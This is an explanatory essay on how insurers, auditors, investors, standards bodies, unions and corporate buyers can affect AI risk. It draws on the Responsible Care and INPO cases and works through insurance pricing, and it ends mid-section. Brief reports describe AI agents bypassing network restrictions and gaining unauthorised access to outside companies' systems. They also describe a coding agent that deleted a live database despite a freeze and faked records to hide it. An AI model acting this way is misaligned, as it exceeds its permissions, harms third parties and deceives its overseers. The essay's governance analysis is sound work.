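# How insurers, auditors, investors, standards bodies, professions, unions and corporate buyers can affect AI risk

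## What private actors can do about AI risk

Private actors can influence how companies build and sell artificial intelligence. They cannot pass laws or forbid a developer to train a model, but each has something developers want and can ask for safer conduct in return. Insurers decide which losses to cover, auditors decide which claims to sign, and investors decide which companies to fund. Standards bodies write technical rules that others cite, professions set conditions on their members' work, unions bargain over the terms of work, and corporate buyers choose among suppliers.

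The AI at issue is transformative AI, meaning AI that could change society as much as the industrial revolution did. Its harms could reach many people who never used it. The comparison dates to 2016, when Karnofsky used it in *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence* to explain what the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) planned to work on. His colleague Muehlhauser complained in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* that most readers pictured something much too small. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and the industrial revolution changed them far more than the Black Death or the two world wars did.

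A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models. California's SB 53, a 2025 law whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, applies the term to developers that train a broadly capable model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The law places further duties on a frontier developer if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million the year before. A lever is something a private actor can grant or withhold that changes what a developer does. Several levers depend on liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused.

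### Who bears the harm

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use covers fraud, cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. Malfunctions range from ordinary unreliability to loss of control, where people can no longer direct or stop a system. Systemic risks include labour market upheaval and reduced human autonomy.

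In cases of misuse, the customer uses AI to attack a stranger. When an employer buys AI to replace staff, it gains at the workers' expense. Accidents sometimes hurt the customer, as when a chatbot gives a business bad advice, but an AI agent, a system that takes actions such as placing orders or running code, can also hurt people who had no part in the sale. This has already happened. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts how, between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal training and tests bypassed network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems at Hugging Face, a separate company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and found three incidents, later four, in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

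*Radical Optionality* describes a common view that competition will push AI companies towards safety without government help, and accepts that this view has some merit. According to *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), companies have reason to make products safe when customers can tell safe products from unsafe ones, and when customers' losses lead to lost sales, a damaged reputation, fines or lawsuits for the company. Losses to people outside the transaction, which economists call externalities, have these consequences much less reliably, so companies will tend to spend too little on preventing them.

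Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million and cuts the chance of a $5 billion accident by one percentage point. It prevents $50 million of expected harm, so it is well worth having. A developer that would end up paying only a tenth of the damage saves just $5 million in expectation, and loses money by installing it. In general, a developer that looks only at its own accounts will buy a safeguard when

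c < s × Δp × H

where c is the cost, Δp the cut in the probability of the accident, H the total harm, and s the share of that harm the developer would pay. In this invented case s would have to exceed 20 per cent. Private levers mostly work, if they work, by raising s or by attaching some other cost to leaving the safeguard out.

An AI provider can spend too little on safety even when nobody outside the supply chain gets hurt. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider that sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot. The provider first chooses how much to spend on safety. The firms then bargain with it over the access fee, add their own safety training and compete for customers. Only the firms bear the losses when the chatbot misbehaves, through fines or damaged reputations. Competition generally drives them to spend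 more on safety than would maximise the industry's joint profit. The provider may spend too little because it recovers, through fees, only part of the gain from its safety work. The model leaves out catastrophic risks, so the result concerns everyday errors, where one would expect the market to do best.

Courts can make developers pay a larger share of the damages, but only if somebody can trace the harm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent that places a harmful order. The contributors include the vendor's web page, the software that retrieved it, the model that acted on it, the company that gave the agent authority to buy, and the review cycle that let the order repeat. Without a record linking decisions to actions, nobody can apportion the loss. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes a similar point about diffuse harms such as false content.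 It adds that AI firms may benefit from activities that make social harms worse, since a powerful model attracts good and bad uses together.

This limits what insurers, investors and buyers can do. An insurer that covers a developer's liability has a financial reason to prevent harm to strangers only to the extent that the developer would have to pay for it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) therefore treats the scope of liability law as the limit on what insurers can regulate. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) is more hopeful, but its example of commercial property owners who replaced their roofs when their insurance premiums rose can obscure this limit, because those owners were protecting their own buildings.

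Investors have a version of the same problem. Tomei and colleagues value an AI investment as E(X) − λσ(X), where E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) is the spread of possible returns and λ is the investor's aversion to risk. They note that the expected return leaves out harm to others unless someone deliberately includes it. A very large fund is a partial exception because it owns shares in so many companies that it bears some of the losses to others itself. A corporate buyer has good reason to pay to protect its own data and operations, but much less reason to pay to protect anyone else's.

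MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 specialists using the Delphi method, in which a panel answers anonymously over several rounds. The panel rated AI users and the general public as most vulnerable, but assigned most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to "governance actors", which include governments, regulators and standards bodies. It also judged that 18 of 24 kinds of risk carry at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe within five years under current practice. These figures are opinions, and MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) cautions against combining them because the categories overlap. The list of roles the experts could hold responsible had no entry for insurers, investors or unions.

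### What each actor can withhold

Earlier surveys sorted private actors by who they are or by the tool they use. The *State of AI Ethics Report* of February 2022 summarises a paper that names nine types of actor, from managers and workers to the media. Tomei and colleagues discuss insurance, auditing, procurement and due diligence as mechanisms. Sorting actors by what they can refuse (insurance cover, approval, capital, labour or custom) has a practical advantage because it leads directly to asking whether the developer could get the same thing from somebody else.

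| Actor | What it can withhold | What it needs from the state |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers | Cover. They set its price, its conditions and the losses it leaves out. | Courts that make developers pay for harm, and clear rulings on which losses a policy may exclude. |
| Auditors | Approval, in the form of a signed opinion on a developer's safety claims. | Accreditation, and laws or public contracts that call for an audit. |
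| Standards bodies | Approval. They write the text against which assessors judge a product or company. | Laws, courts and public tenders that refer to the standard. |
| Investors | Capital, and the votes that come with shares. | Securities and company law that compels disclosure and protects shareholders' rights. |
| Professions | Approval and labour. They can admit, discipline and expel members. | Statutes that reserve certain work for licensed people. |
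| Unions | Labour, through bargaining and strikes. | Labour law that protects organising and the right to strike. |
| Corporate buyers | Custom, and the contract terms attached to it. | Courts that enforce those terms. |

Private governance relies on public law. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside checks on leading AI companies, recommends that governments approve or reject insurers' pending requests to exclude AI-related harm from cover, and that they use public contracts to require frontier companies to hold explicit cover for AI risks. It also suggests that they could require an audit before buying AI services for sectors such as health and defence.

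California's SB 53 already gives some private actors a limited role in managing AI risk. A large frontier developer must publish a document that describes, among other things, how it approaches national and international standards and how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk. When it releases a model, it must also say how far outside evaluators took part. These duties only require disclosure and do not let an assessor block a release. According to OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework*, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 share requirements with SB 53, so private actors may have a similar role in all three states.

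### RAND's framework

In June 2026 the American research institute RAND published *Looking Beyond the Government’s Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026), a study of what business and civil society can do about transformative AI. It starts from the view that governments alone are unlikely to manage the risks in time, because private firms do most of the frontier work and technical progress is faster than rulemaking. The study draws on a targeted literature review, semistructured interviews with practitioners, and observations from five tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an imagined crisis. Girven wrote in October 2025 that his team had run 52 two-hour exercises in a year, each set after the arrival of artificial general intelligence, for a total of more than 1,400 player hours.

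The study describes three roles for nongovernmental actors. One, which falls to AI companies and their customers, is to manage technical and operational risk during development and use. Frontier developers, cloud providers and firms that use AI in high-risk settings could keep a separate risk function, set up formal routes for escalating concerns, and write safety cases (structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough). Smaller users could start more simply by naming a responsible executive, listing their AI uses, roughly sorting those uses by risk, and giving a person a way to override the system where the consequences are serious.

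Another role is to shape incentives, which Cibralic and colleagues assign to major purchasers, investors, insurers and industry consortia. They recommend that these actors write safety criteria into procurement, due diligence and assurance, so that developers with sound risk management win business and funding, and common standards spread across sectors. The remaining role, supporting social stability and public trust, falls to unions, professional bodies, employers, philanthropies and community organisations. Cibralic and colleagues recommend that these groups plan for workforce transitions, invest in retraining and redeployment, strengthen local resilience to shocks, and communicate credibly about what AI can and cannot safely do.

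RAND's main recommendations give unions and professions the modest role of softening the effects of AI after others have decided how to build it. Both seem able to help shape incentives too, because they have some control over labour that developers and their customers need.

Cibralic and colleagues describe the actions as feasible under existing legal and market conditions, but do not measure whether any of them makes a developer safer. Interviews and games can show what informed people expect to do and where they would get stuck, but a game in which an insurer demands better safeguards is weak evidence that a real insurer would, or that the developer would comply. *Beyond Regulation*, an unsigned commentary from the Institute for Sustainable Development, objects that a recent RAND report that makes the same proposals relies too heavily on voluntary governance by the companies that use AI.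 It likens this to handing car buyers a blueprint for making their own seatbelts, and would place liability on the makers of the underlying models. The third-party problem partly supports this objection, which applies more to RAND's advice to users than to its advice to insurers and investors, who can put pressure on the makers directly.

In another RAND study, *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 US experts in early 2025 about 11 categories of measure. The experts rated voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks as the most promising, and mandatory audits and mandatory standards as among the least. The MIT researchers drew nearly the opposite lesson from their own panel, concluding that voluntary action by developers is insufficient because a company that slows down for safety puts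 itself at a competitive disadvantage. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the RAND panel was weighing feasibility as well as desirability. Its members thought comprehensive federal action unlikely for five to ten years and had little optimism about any category. A voluntary standard can top such a ranking because companies can adopt it immediately, regardless of how much it achieves.

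### Constraint or legitimation

A private measure is a constraint if it makes a developer act more safely than it otherwise would. It is legitimation if it makes an activity look supervised, and so shields it from stricter control, without making it safer. The central question about all seven actors is which of these they mainly provide when a technology is dangerous. Legitimation can be worse than no measure at all, because it may make lawmakers and the public less vigilant.

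In the past, some private overseers could punish the firms they checked, while others depended on those firms for fees. Before the United States had a central bank, as Rosenbacke and colleagues recount, New York's banks supervised one another through their clearing house. When rumours spread about a member, the clearing house inspected its affairs and published the results, and it suspended or expelled any bank that did not pass. Arthur Andersen, by contrast, took millions in fees from the energy company Enron while auditing it. Andersen signed Enron's accounts, and both firms collapsed.

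Rosenbacke and colleagues are pessimistic about AI under present arrangements. They argue that outside evaluators can examine and warn but cannot stop anything, and that investors have given more weight to speed than to risk. They cite an estimate that Anthropic entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, much of it committed years ahead. Commitments of this size suggest how much pressure a cautious shareholder or auditor would have to resist. Tomei and colleagues are more hopeful. They think standardised disclosure could turn insurance, audits, procurement and due diligence into powerful incentives, though they do not claim that market forces alone can protect society.

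Outsiders usually cannot tell from a clean audit opinion, or from a company's voluntary promise to a government, whether the audit or promise changed the developer's behavior. The evidence has to come from what the developer did differently, such as holding back a release or paying for a safeguard it would not otherwise have funded.

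## How to tell whether private oversight makes a technology safer

Four questions help to separate the private schemes that make a technology safer from the rest.

1. Can the overseer refuse, and has it done so? A power of expulsion counts for little if the overseer has never used it. A credible threat may rarely need carrying out, but there should be at least one refusal on record that hurt somebody.
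2. Can it see what it judges? In its 2011 report, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling recalls a voluntary programme in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission left large investment banks to assess their own risks. The agency's chairman ended it in 2008 as "fundamentally flawed", after banks had misjudged what a fall in house prices would do to them.
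3. Who loses if it is wrong? The American Petroleum Institute wrote safety standards for offshore drilling while also serving as the oil industry's main lobbyist. Industry representatives told the commission that its standards increasingly expressed the "lowest common denominator". Overseers who live on fees from the firms they check have a related problem, which an experiment on auditors' pay in India has measured.
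4. Did harm fall compared with similar firms outside the scheme? Harm also falls because of new laws or better equipment, and a simple before-and-after comparison credits the scheme with all of it.

Only the comparison with outsiders measures safety. The other answers are predictors of it, but an observer can get them before anything has gone wrong. They may be the only evidence available for a technology whose worst accidents have not happened yet.

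### Legitimation and plain failure

Suppose a scheme directly prevents an amount of harm d. Suppose its existence also lowers the probability of stricter outside control by p, and that such control would have prevented an amount g. The net benefit of the scheme is

d − p × g

Legitimation means that d is zero or less and p is above zero, because legislators, regulators, courts or customers relax when the scheme exists. A scheme that merely fails also has a d of zero, but nobody relaxes because of it, so p is zero too. It wastes its members' money and leaves the public no better or worse off. Some schemes do real good but displace something better, and their overall effect depends on the sizes of d and p × g. The value of p depends on how voluntary schemes affect lawmaking, and it can be negative if a scheme gives legislators a text to copy.

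A standard can mislead outsiders even when nobody intends it to. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* points out that firms may adopt the outward form of a standard through deception or naivety. It also describes a "smoke screen" effect. Without a common standard, firms respond to public pressure in different ways, and outsiders can use the differences to identify the worst. A common standard makes the firms look alike, and after an accident a member can cite its membership as proof of care.

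Coal ash is a likely example. American power companies that had opposed regulation of this toxic waste offered a voluntary action plan, and the Environmental Protection Agency held off on regulating. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee failed and released more than a billion gallons of coal ash slurry. The commission presents this as a warning about self-policing, but it also notes that political opposition had already blocked regulation, so the plan may have changed little.

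### Responsible Care

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent, and polls showed that most people did not distinguish between companies. Canadian chemical makers launched a programme called Responsible Care in 1985. The main US trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted it at the end of the decade and required its members to take part.

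The American version had ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices, but it set no targets for results. The pollution code asked for "ongoing reduction" of waste without giving an amount, and King and Lenox observe that a firm could comply by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress each year. One board member of the association described its approach to laggards as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but never did so for non-compliance, according to *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013).

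Outsiders could find out little about what participating facilities were doing. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that in 1992 a campaign group telephoned 192 of these facilities with nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. Only 58 per cent responded, and 17 per cent of those that did answered every question.

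King and Lenox published their test of the programme in 2000. It covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 chemical firms and used federal records of toxic releases from 1987 to 1996. For each facility they added up 246 chemicals, weighted by danger:

E = sum over all chemicals of (pounds released ÷ reportable quantity)

The reportable quantity is the size of accidental spill that requires emergency action. It is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. Large plants and some product lines emit more, so King and Lenox predicted each facility's emissions for each year from its size and line of business, then scored the facility by how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction. They compared members of the association with chemical firms outside it. The sample included 130 members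 in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

Firms that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to belong to the programme, as were large firms and those with well-known names. After 1990, members improved their scores more slowly than non-members, by 0.045 points a year on a scale where one point is roughly a standard deviation. When King and Lenox controlled for every fixed difference between firms, members still improved more slowly, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. This test depends on the few firms that joined or left after 1990, so it could easily miss a real effect. King and Lenox are more confident that the programme did not speed up improvement than that it slowed it down.

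Toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half across the whole industry, so without the comparison group Responsible Care would have looked like a success. But the comparison also has a flaw. Non-members began to improve faster after 1990, while members did not. One explanation King and Lenox offer is that the programme drew public attention to the firms outside it, in which case some of its benefit went to the comparison group.

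The emissions data give reason to doubt that the programme succeeded, although the Deepwater Horizon commission considered it a success and attributed that to peer pressure among executives.

### Who joins, and why it matters

Selection bias arises when the firms that join a scheme would have behaved differently from other firms anyway. A simple comparison measures two things at once:

observed gap = effect of the scheme + gap that would have existed without it

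Comparing members with non-members can make a useless scheme look good if careful firms join first because the code requires no changes from them. It can also make a useful scheme look bad if heavy polluters join to deflect criticism or to get help. Suppose non-members cut emissions by 4 per cent a year and members by 2 per cent. The scheme looks harmful, but if the members' older plants would have managed only 1 per cent without it, it has doubled their annual cuts.

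Adverse selection is economists' term for bad performers joining a scheme to hide among good ones. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox 2004) treats it, along with free riding, as one of the basic problems of self-regulation. Adverse selection harms the scheme itself and is distinct from selection bias, which makes the scheme's effects harder to measure.

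Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to remove the bias with instrumental variables, which are factors that push a firm into the scheme but do not otherwise affect the outcome. In their example, local pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey may persuade the whole company to join, which makes a Dow plant in Louisiana a member for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. The method assumes that cleaner processes developed at one plant do not spread to the others.

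A study of 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 found that membership of the programme did not, on average, reduce pollution intensity (pollution adjusted for plant size). In several versions of the calculation, membership raised toxicity-weighted air pollution intensity by 7 to 9 per cent. The results also suggest that firms that found pollution hard to cut were more likely to join, which would make uncorrected comparisons unfair to the programme. Correcting for this still revealed no benefit. Li and colleagues report that the published version of the study found worse environmental performance among members.

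The record on accidents is better. Li and colleagues cite research by the same two economists in which members had significantly fewer workplace accidents than comparable plants between 1988 and 2001. When Li and colleagues ran a similar model on 1995 to 2010, the effect had disappeared. Either the gains came early or other firms caught up. Members may have done better on accidents than on pollution because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while toxic emissions mostly harm its neighbours.

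### What compulsory certification added

When the findings reached the press in 2002, an association official told the Duke Chronicle, the student newspaper at Lenox's university, that a modern management system had replaced the old codes (*fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). From 2005, members also had to obtain certification from independent auditors and renew it every three years. King explains in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that he had come to see impartial checking and outside coercion as marks of effective programmes, and certification provided some of that checking.

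Two teams measured what it achieved by comparing changes over time:

effect = change at member plants − change at non-member plants

This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any constant gap between the groups and any trend they share. *Third‐Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) applied it to 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no such effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years. Both studies could have missed a small effect, particularly on accidents, which are rare.

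The 2013 draft by Vidovic and colleagues suggests why certification may have done so little. Auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting and pursuing environmental goals, but the standard set no limit on its emissions. Government rules also grew to cover 75 per cent of the programme's original activities by 2002, up from 13 per cent in 1988, which left less for a private certificate to add. However, the draft also cites two careful studies in which facilities certified to ISO 14001, the international standard on which the programme's certification was modelled, cut pollution more than others.

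The evidence only partly supports calling Responsible Care legitimation. Its effect on pollution, d, appears to have been zero or worse, yet policymakers held it up as an example to other industries. The value of p is less certain, because it remains unproven that the programme held off regulation. Regulation grew a great deal during the programme's first 14 years, so any protection it gave the industry was incomplete, but nobody knows how fast the law would have grown without it.

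### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. That December the nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit that inspects its members' plants. It has 300 staff and about 60 people on loan from the industry, according to *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026).

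The *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026 by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission with a part written by INPO, describes how INPO now reviews plants. INPO visits each plant about every two years. In a full peer review, 18 to 25 experts examine everything from maintenance to leadership and watch crews handle simulated emergencies. Full reviews alternate with visits by a team of four, or more if the plant has performed poorly. Between visits, INPO staff check each plant's data for signs of decline. They grade performance from 1 (best) to 5 and report to the utility's chief executive.

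Those grades matter because rivals see them. As the Deepwater Horizon commission described the practice in 2011, INPO's president gathered the utilities' chief executives in a private room once a year and showed them every site's grade. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 triggered a shutdown, and no plant had received that grade since the late 1980s. Grades also affected premiums at the industry's mutual insurer, which covers losses at the plants and is separate from the nuclear insurance pools that write liability cover. The insurer expected its policyholders to belong to INPO, and its board would quickly have discussed withdrawing cover from any that left.

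The public does not see INPO's grades. Ellis, a former head of INPO, says this confidentiality helps make its system of accountability work, presumably because plant staff speak more freely. But it also means outsiders have to take much of INPO's record on trust.

INPO has used its power, though slowly. From December 1984, its inspectors reported pervasive safety problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including employees asleep on the job. INPO helped remove the utility's leaders in 1988, after the plant had been shut down. King and Lenox also note that INPO has twice shown its assessments to the federal regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case.

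### Testing the usual explanation

People usually credit INPO's success to its sanctions, the industry's shared reputation and the regulator behind it. Comparing INPO with Responsible Care roughly tests these explanations, since a feature both programmes had cannot by itself explain why they turned out differently.

Shared reputation does badly on this test. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) quotes a nuclear executive as saying "we sink or swim together", but chemical makers were in much the same position after Bhopal. How an industry can repair its reputation may matter. King and Lenox point out that a trade association can protect its members by improving public perception instead of fixing the underlying problem. Chemical makers could do that while emissions continued, but advertising would hardly have restored the nuclear industry's reputation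 after a second meltdown.

The case for sanctions is stronger. Both bodies had formal power to discipline members, but INPO could also report a utility's problems to people who could hurt it. However, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* attributes most of INPO's influence to peer pressure, with the link to insurance coming later. Peach Bottom suggests that peer pressure alone can take years to work. Chemical makers had several regulators, but no outsider had to verify that they followed the codes. INPO inspected nuclear plants, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could act on its findings.

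The industries differed in other ways too. King and Lenox note that fewer companies ran reactors and that government regulation had reduced competition between them, so a utility could help a struggling neighbour without losing customers to it. With only two programmes to compare and at least five differences between them, nobody can tell which difference explains their results.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that frontier AI developers also share a collective reputation that one disaster could ruin. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws on nuclear power and aviation to argue that industry consortia can play an important part in safety, including the Frontier Model Forum, which leading AI companies formed. There are few frontier developers, as there were few nuclear utilities. But they compete hard, and the chemical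 industry's experience suggests that fear of a shared loss of reputation will not be enough to make them discipline one another.

### Why INPO's effect is hard to isolate

Every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, so there are no non-members to compare them with. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that in concentrated industries, nearly all firms typically adopt a scheme at about the same time. Comparing the years before and after 1979 does not isolate INPO's effect either, because the presidential inquiry into Three Mile Island called for strict federal standards as well as self-policing.

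Serious accidents are also too rare for a count of them to give a reliable rate. About 100 reactors running for some 45 years make 4,500 reactor-years. If none had a meltdown, the true rate could still be as high as one per 1,500 reactor-years, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Even if the rate were known exactly, it would not show who had lowered it.

Lesser failures are more frequent and so more informative. In its own account in the NRC's national report, INPO says that unplanned shutdowns have decreased markedly and safety systems have become more reliable. It also mentions leaks that had corroded reactor cooling systems and led it to start special reviews in 2003, so peer inspection did not prevent every serious lapse. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that 1998 research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology linked INPO's work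 to fewer unexpected shutdowns. But an emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million, so utilities had good reason to avoid them even without INPO.

Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers, so a group of non-members may now be forming. Researchers may one day compare this group with members, but they would face selection bias again, since the newcomers differ from the utilities in reactor design, size and attitude to safety.

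The NRC, the regulator behind INPO, plans to inspect less. Its *Summary of the Reactor Oversight Process Bi‑Monthly Public Meeting* (2025) records that staff presented changes to baseline inspections in September 2025. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, has defended plans for fewer inspections by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture, and told Camacho that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". INPO probably has a positive d, but its good reputation now also helps to justify weaker public control. If utilities listened to their peers partly because a regulator backed those peers, fewer federal inspections will also reduce d.

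## Insuring everyday AI losses

The nuclear industry's mutual insurer could use INPO's grades to decide which plants to charge more. Nobody gives such grades to companies that use AI, so an insurer that covers them has to judge the risk itself. Most of the losses are fairly ordinary. A Canadian tribunal made Air Canada pay a passenger 812 Canadian dollars after the airline's chatbot invented a refund policy. The software company Replit's coding agent deleted a live database despite an instruction to freeze all changes, then faked about 4,000 records to cover up the deletion.

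Much of the writing on how to insure everyday AI losses comes from people with a stake in the answer. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco firm that certifies and insures AI agents. Its chief executive was Anthropic's first product hire, according to Fortune (2025). Trout's 36 co-authors, who do not necessarily endorse everything in the paper, include employees of the insurers QBE and Generali, the broker Aon, Anthropic and OpenAI. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation with one author on the paper, lists it among its own research. Rosanes, in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, reports that some people in the industry think the paper's warnings are overstated and point to AIUC's commercial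 interest.

The other main source is *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, which Gregory Allen wrote in 2026 for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Fathom, a nonprofit, funded it and developed one of the ideas it recommends. Someone from Fathom also co-wrote the AIUC paper.

### What an underwriter does

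An underwriter decides whether to insure a client and on what terms, starting with which losses the policy covers. Older business policies usually do not mention AI, so they may cover AI losses by default. Insurers call this silent cover, and Trout and colleagues put more than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI agents in this category. Clients may learn whether such a policy covers a loss only when a judge decides. CSIS cites Meta, which lost a dispute in Delaware in February 2026 over whether more than 20 insurers had to defend it against thousands of claims about social media addiction. Clear wording avoids such disputes and can also change what a client does. If a policy covers mistakes in the client's own set-up but not faults in the underlying model, the insurer needs logs that show where an error arose and so has a reason to insist that clients keep them.

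The underwriter also needs to know how often losses happen and what they cost. Public databases of AI incidents rarely give costs, and many lawsuits are settled privately. AIUC estimates that reported incidents doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while use grew about 4.5-fold a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by roughly 80 per cent over that period. Trout and colleagues call the data too noisy for strong conclusions. The largest claims have grown. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, is suing Google for at least $110 million over false statements in its AI search summaries. Claims data can improve safety as well as pricing if insurers pool it and work out which precautions prevent losses, as they did for anaesthesia.

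When choosing clients, an underwriter would ask whether a system acts or only recommends, whether it deals with the public, and how closely people supervise it. The underwriter would also ask who is responsible for the system and whether that person understands it. One test of understanding is the "rule of two", under which an agent should have at most two of three powers: processing untrusted input, reading private data, and communicating externally or making important changes. Clients often fill in questionnaires wrongly, so Trout and colleagues want insurers to rely more on technical tests. Performance evaluations measure how often a system fails in normal use. In red teaming, testers attack the system to find out how badly it can fail. A client that fails these tests can operate without insurance, but many businesses will not deal with a supplier that cannot prove it is insured.

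Trout and colleagues propose a pricing formula that, slightly simplified, is

premium = (probability × severity × amount of use × adjustments) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Insurers adjust premiums for the system's design, the client's industry and the chance that a single fault will hit many clients at once. They can also lower premiums to reward precautions. Nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40 per cent based on engineering reports, and cyber insurers commonly offer good clients discounts of up to 25 per cent.

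A policy also has a deductible, the part of each loss that the client pays first, and a limit, the most that the insurer will pay. Both leave the client with some reason to be careful. The limit usually applies to each event, so the policy has to define an event. After the attacks on the World Trade Center, billions of dollars depended on whether the destruction of the two towers was one event or two. An AI policy would have to specify whether a thousand similar errors caused by one bad dataset count as one event.

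Risks can change a lot before a policy comes up for renewal. Trout and colleagues say that the length of task an AI agent can complete alone doubles about every four months, which makes it eight times longer by the end of a one-year policy. They recommend that insurers start with quarterly tests, and raise premiums or refuse renewal for clients that don't fix the problems found. Later, cloud companies and model developers could tell insurers directly whether a client had switched off a content filter or how often its agents moved money.

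When a client makes a claim, the insurer can refuse to pay if the client broke the policy's conditions, such as through gross negligence. It can also send specialists to contain the damage and require a report on the causes before it settles. But insurers sometimes expect to save more by paying for lawyers than for engineers. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, concedes that some cyber insurers have supplied lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the client, because the findings could become evidence of negligence. Although this makes the client less likely to lose in court, it also makes a repeat of the attack more likely.

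### Four firms and one safeguard

Moral hazard is the reduced incentive to take care when someone else will pay for the loss. A firm is judgment-proof if it owns too little to pay for the harm it may cause, so liability only partly deters it. Insurance creates moral hazard but can also correct for judgment-proofness, depending on how the insurer sets the premium.

Suppose an AI system has a 2 per cent chance each year of causing a $50 million loss to other people. The expected loss is $1 million a year. A safeguard that costs $0.3 million a year would halve the chance of a loss, so it is worth having because it prevents $0.5 million of expected harm a year. Suppose also that an insurer charges 1.3 times the expected loss, and that each firm cares only about its own average yearly cost.

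| Firm | Cost without safeguard | Cost with safeguard | Buys it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninsured, able to pay the whole loss | $1.0m | $0.5m + $0.3m = $0.8m | Yes |
| Insured, flat premium | $1.3m | $1.3m + $0.3m = $1.6m | No |
| Insured, risk-based premium | $1.3m | $0.65m + $0.3m = $0.95m | Yes |
| Uninsured, with only $10m in assets | $0.2m | $0.1m + $0.3m = $0.4m | No |

With a flat premium, the firm no longer has a financial reason to buy the safeguard. A risk-based premium restores that reason, because the safeguard saves the firm $0.65 million in premiums. This saving is larger than the expected harm the safeguard prevents, because the insurer's mark-up also falls with the risk.

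This only works if the insurer can verify the safeguard and gives a large enough discount. The firm needs at least 23 per cent off its $1.3 million premium to recover the $0.3 million, which the best discounts in cyber insurance would barely provide. A deductible is a poor substitute here. If the premium is the same with or without the safeguard, the firm gains only a one percentage point lower chance of paying the deductible, so the deductible would have to exceed $30 million to make the safeguard worth buying.

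The firm with $10 million in assets can lose no more than that, so the safeguard saves it only $0.1 million a year. It has even less reason to buy insurance, because full cover and the safeguard together would cost at least $0.95 million a year to remove an expected loss of $0.2 million. A cheaper policy with a $40 million limit would not help, because it would still owe the victims $10 million, which is everything it has. The firm will probably stay uninsured unless a customer or the law requires cover.

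### When insurance makes firms more careful

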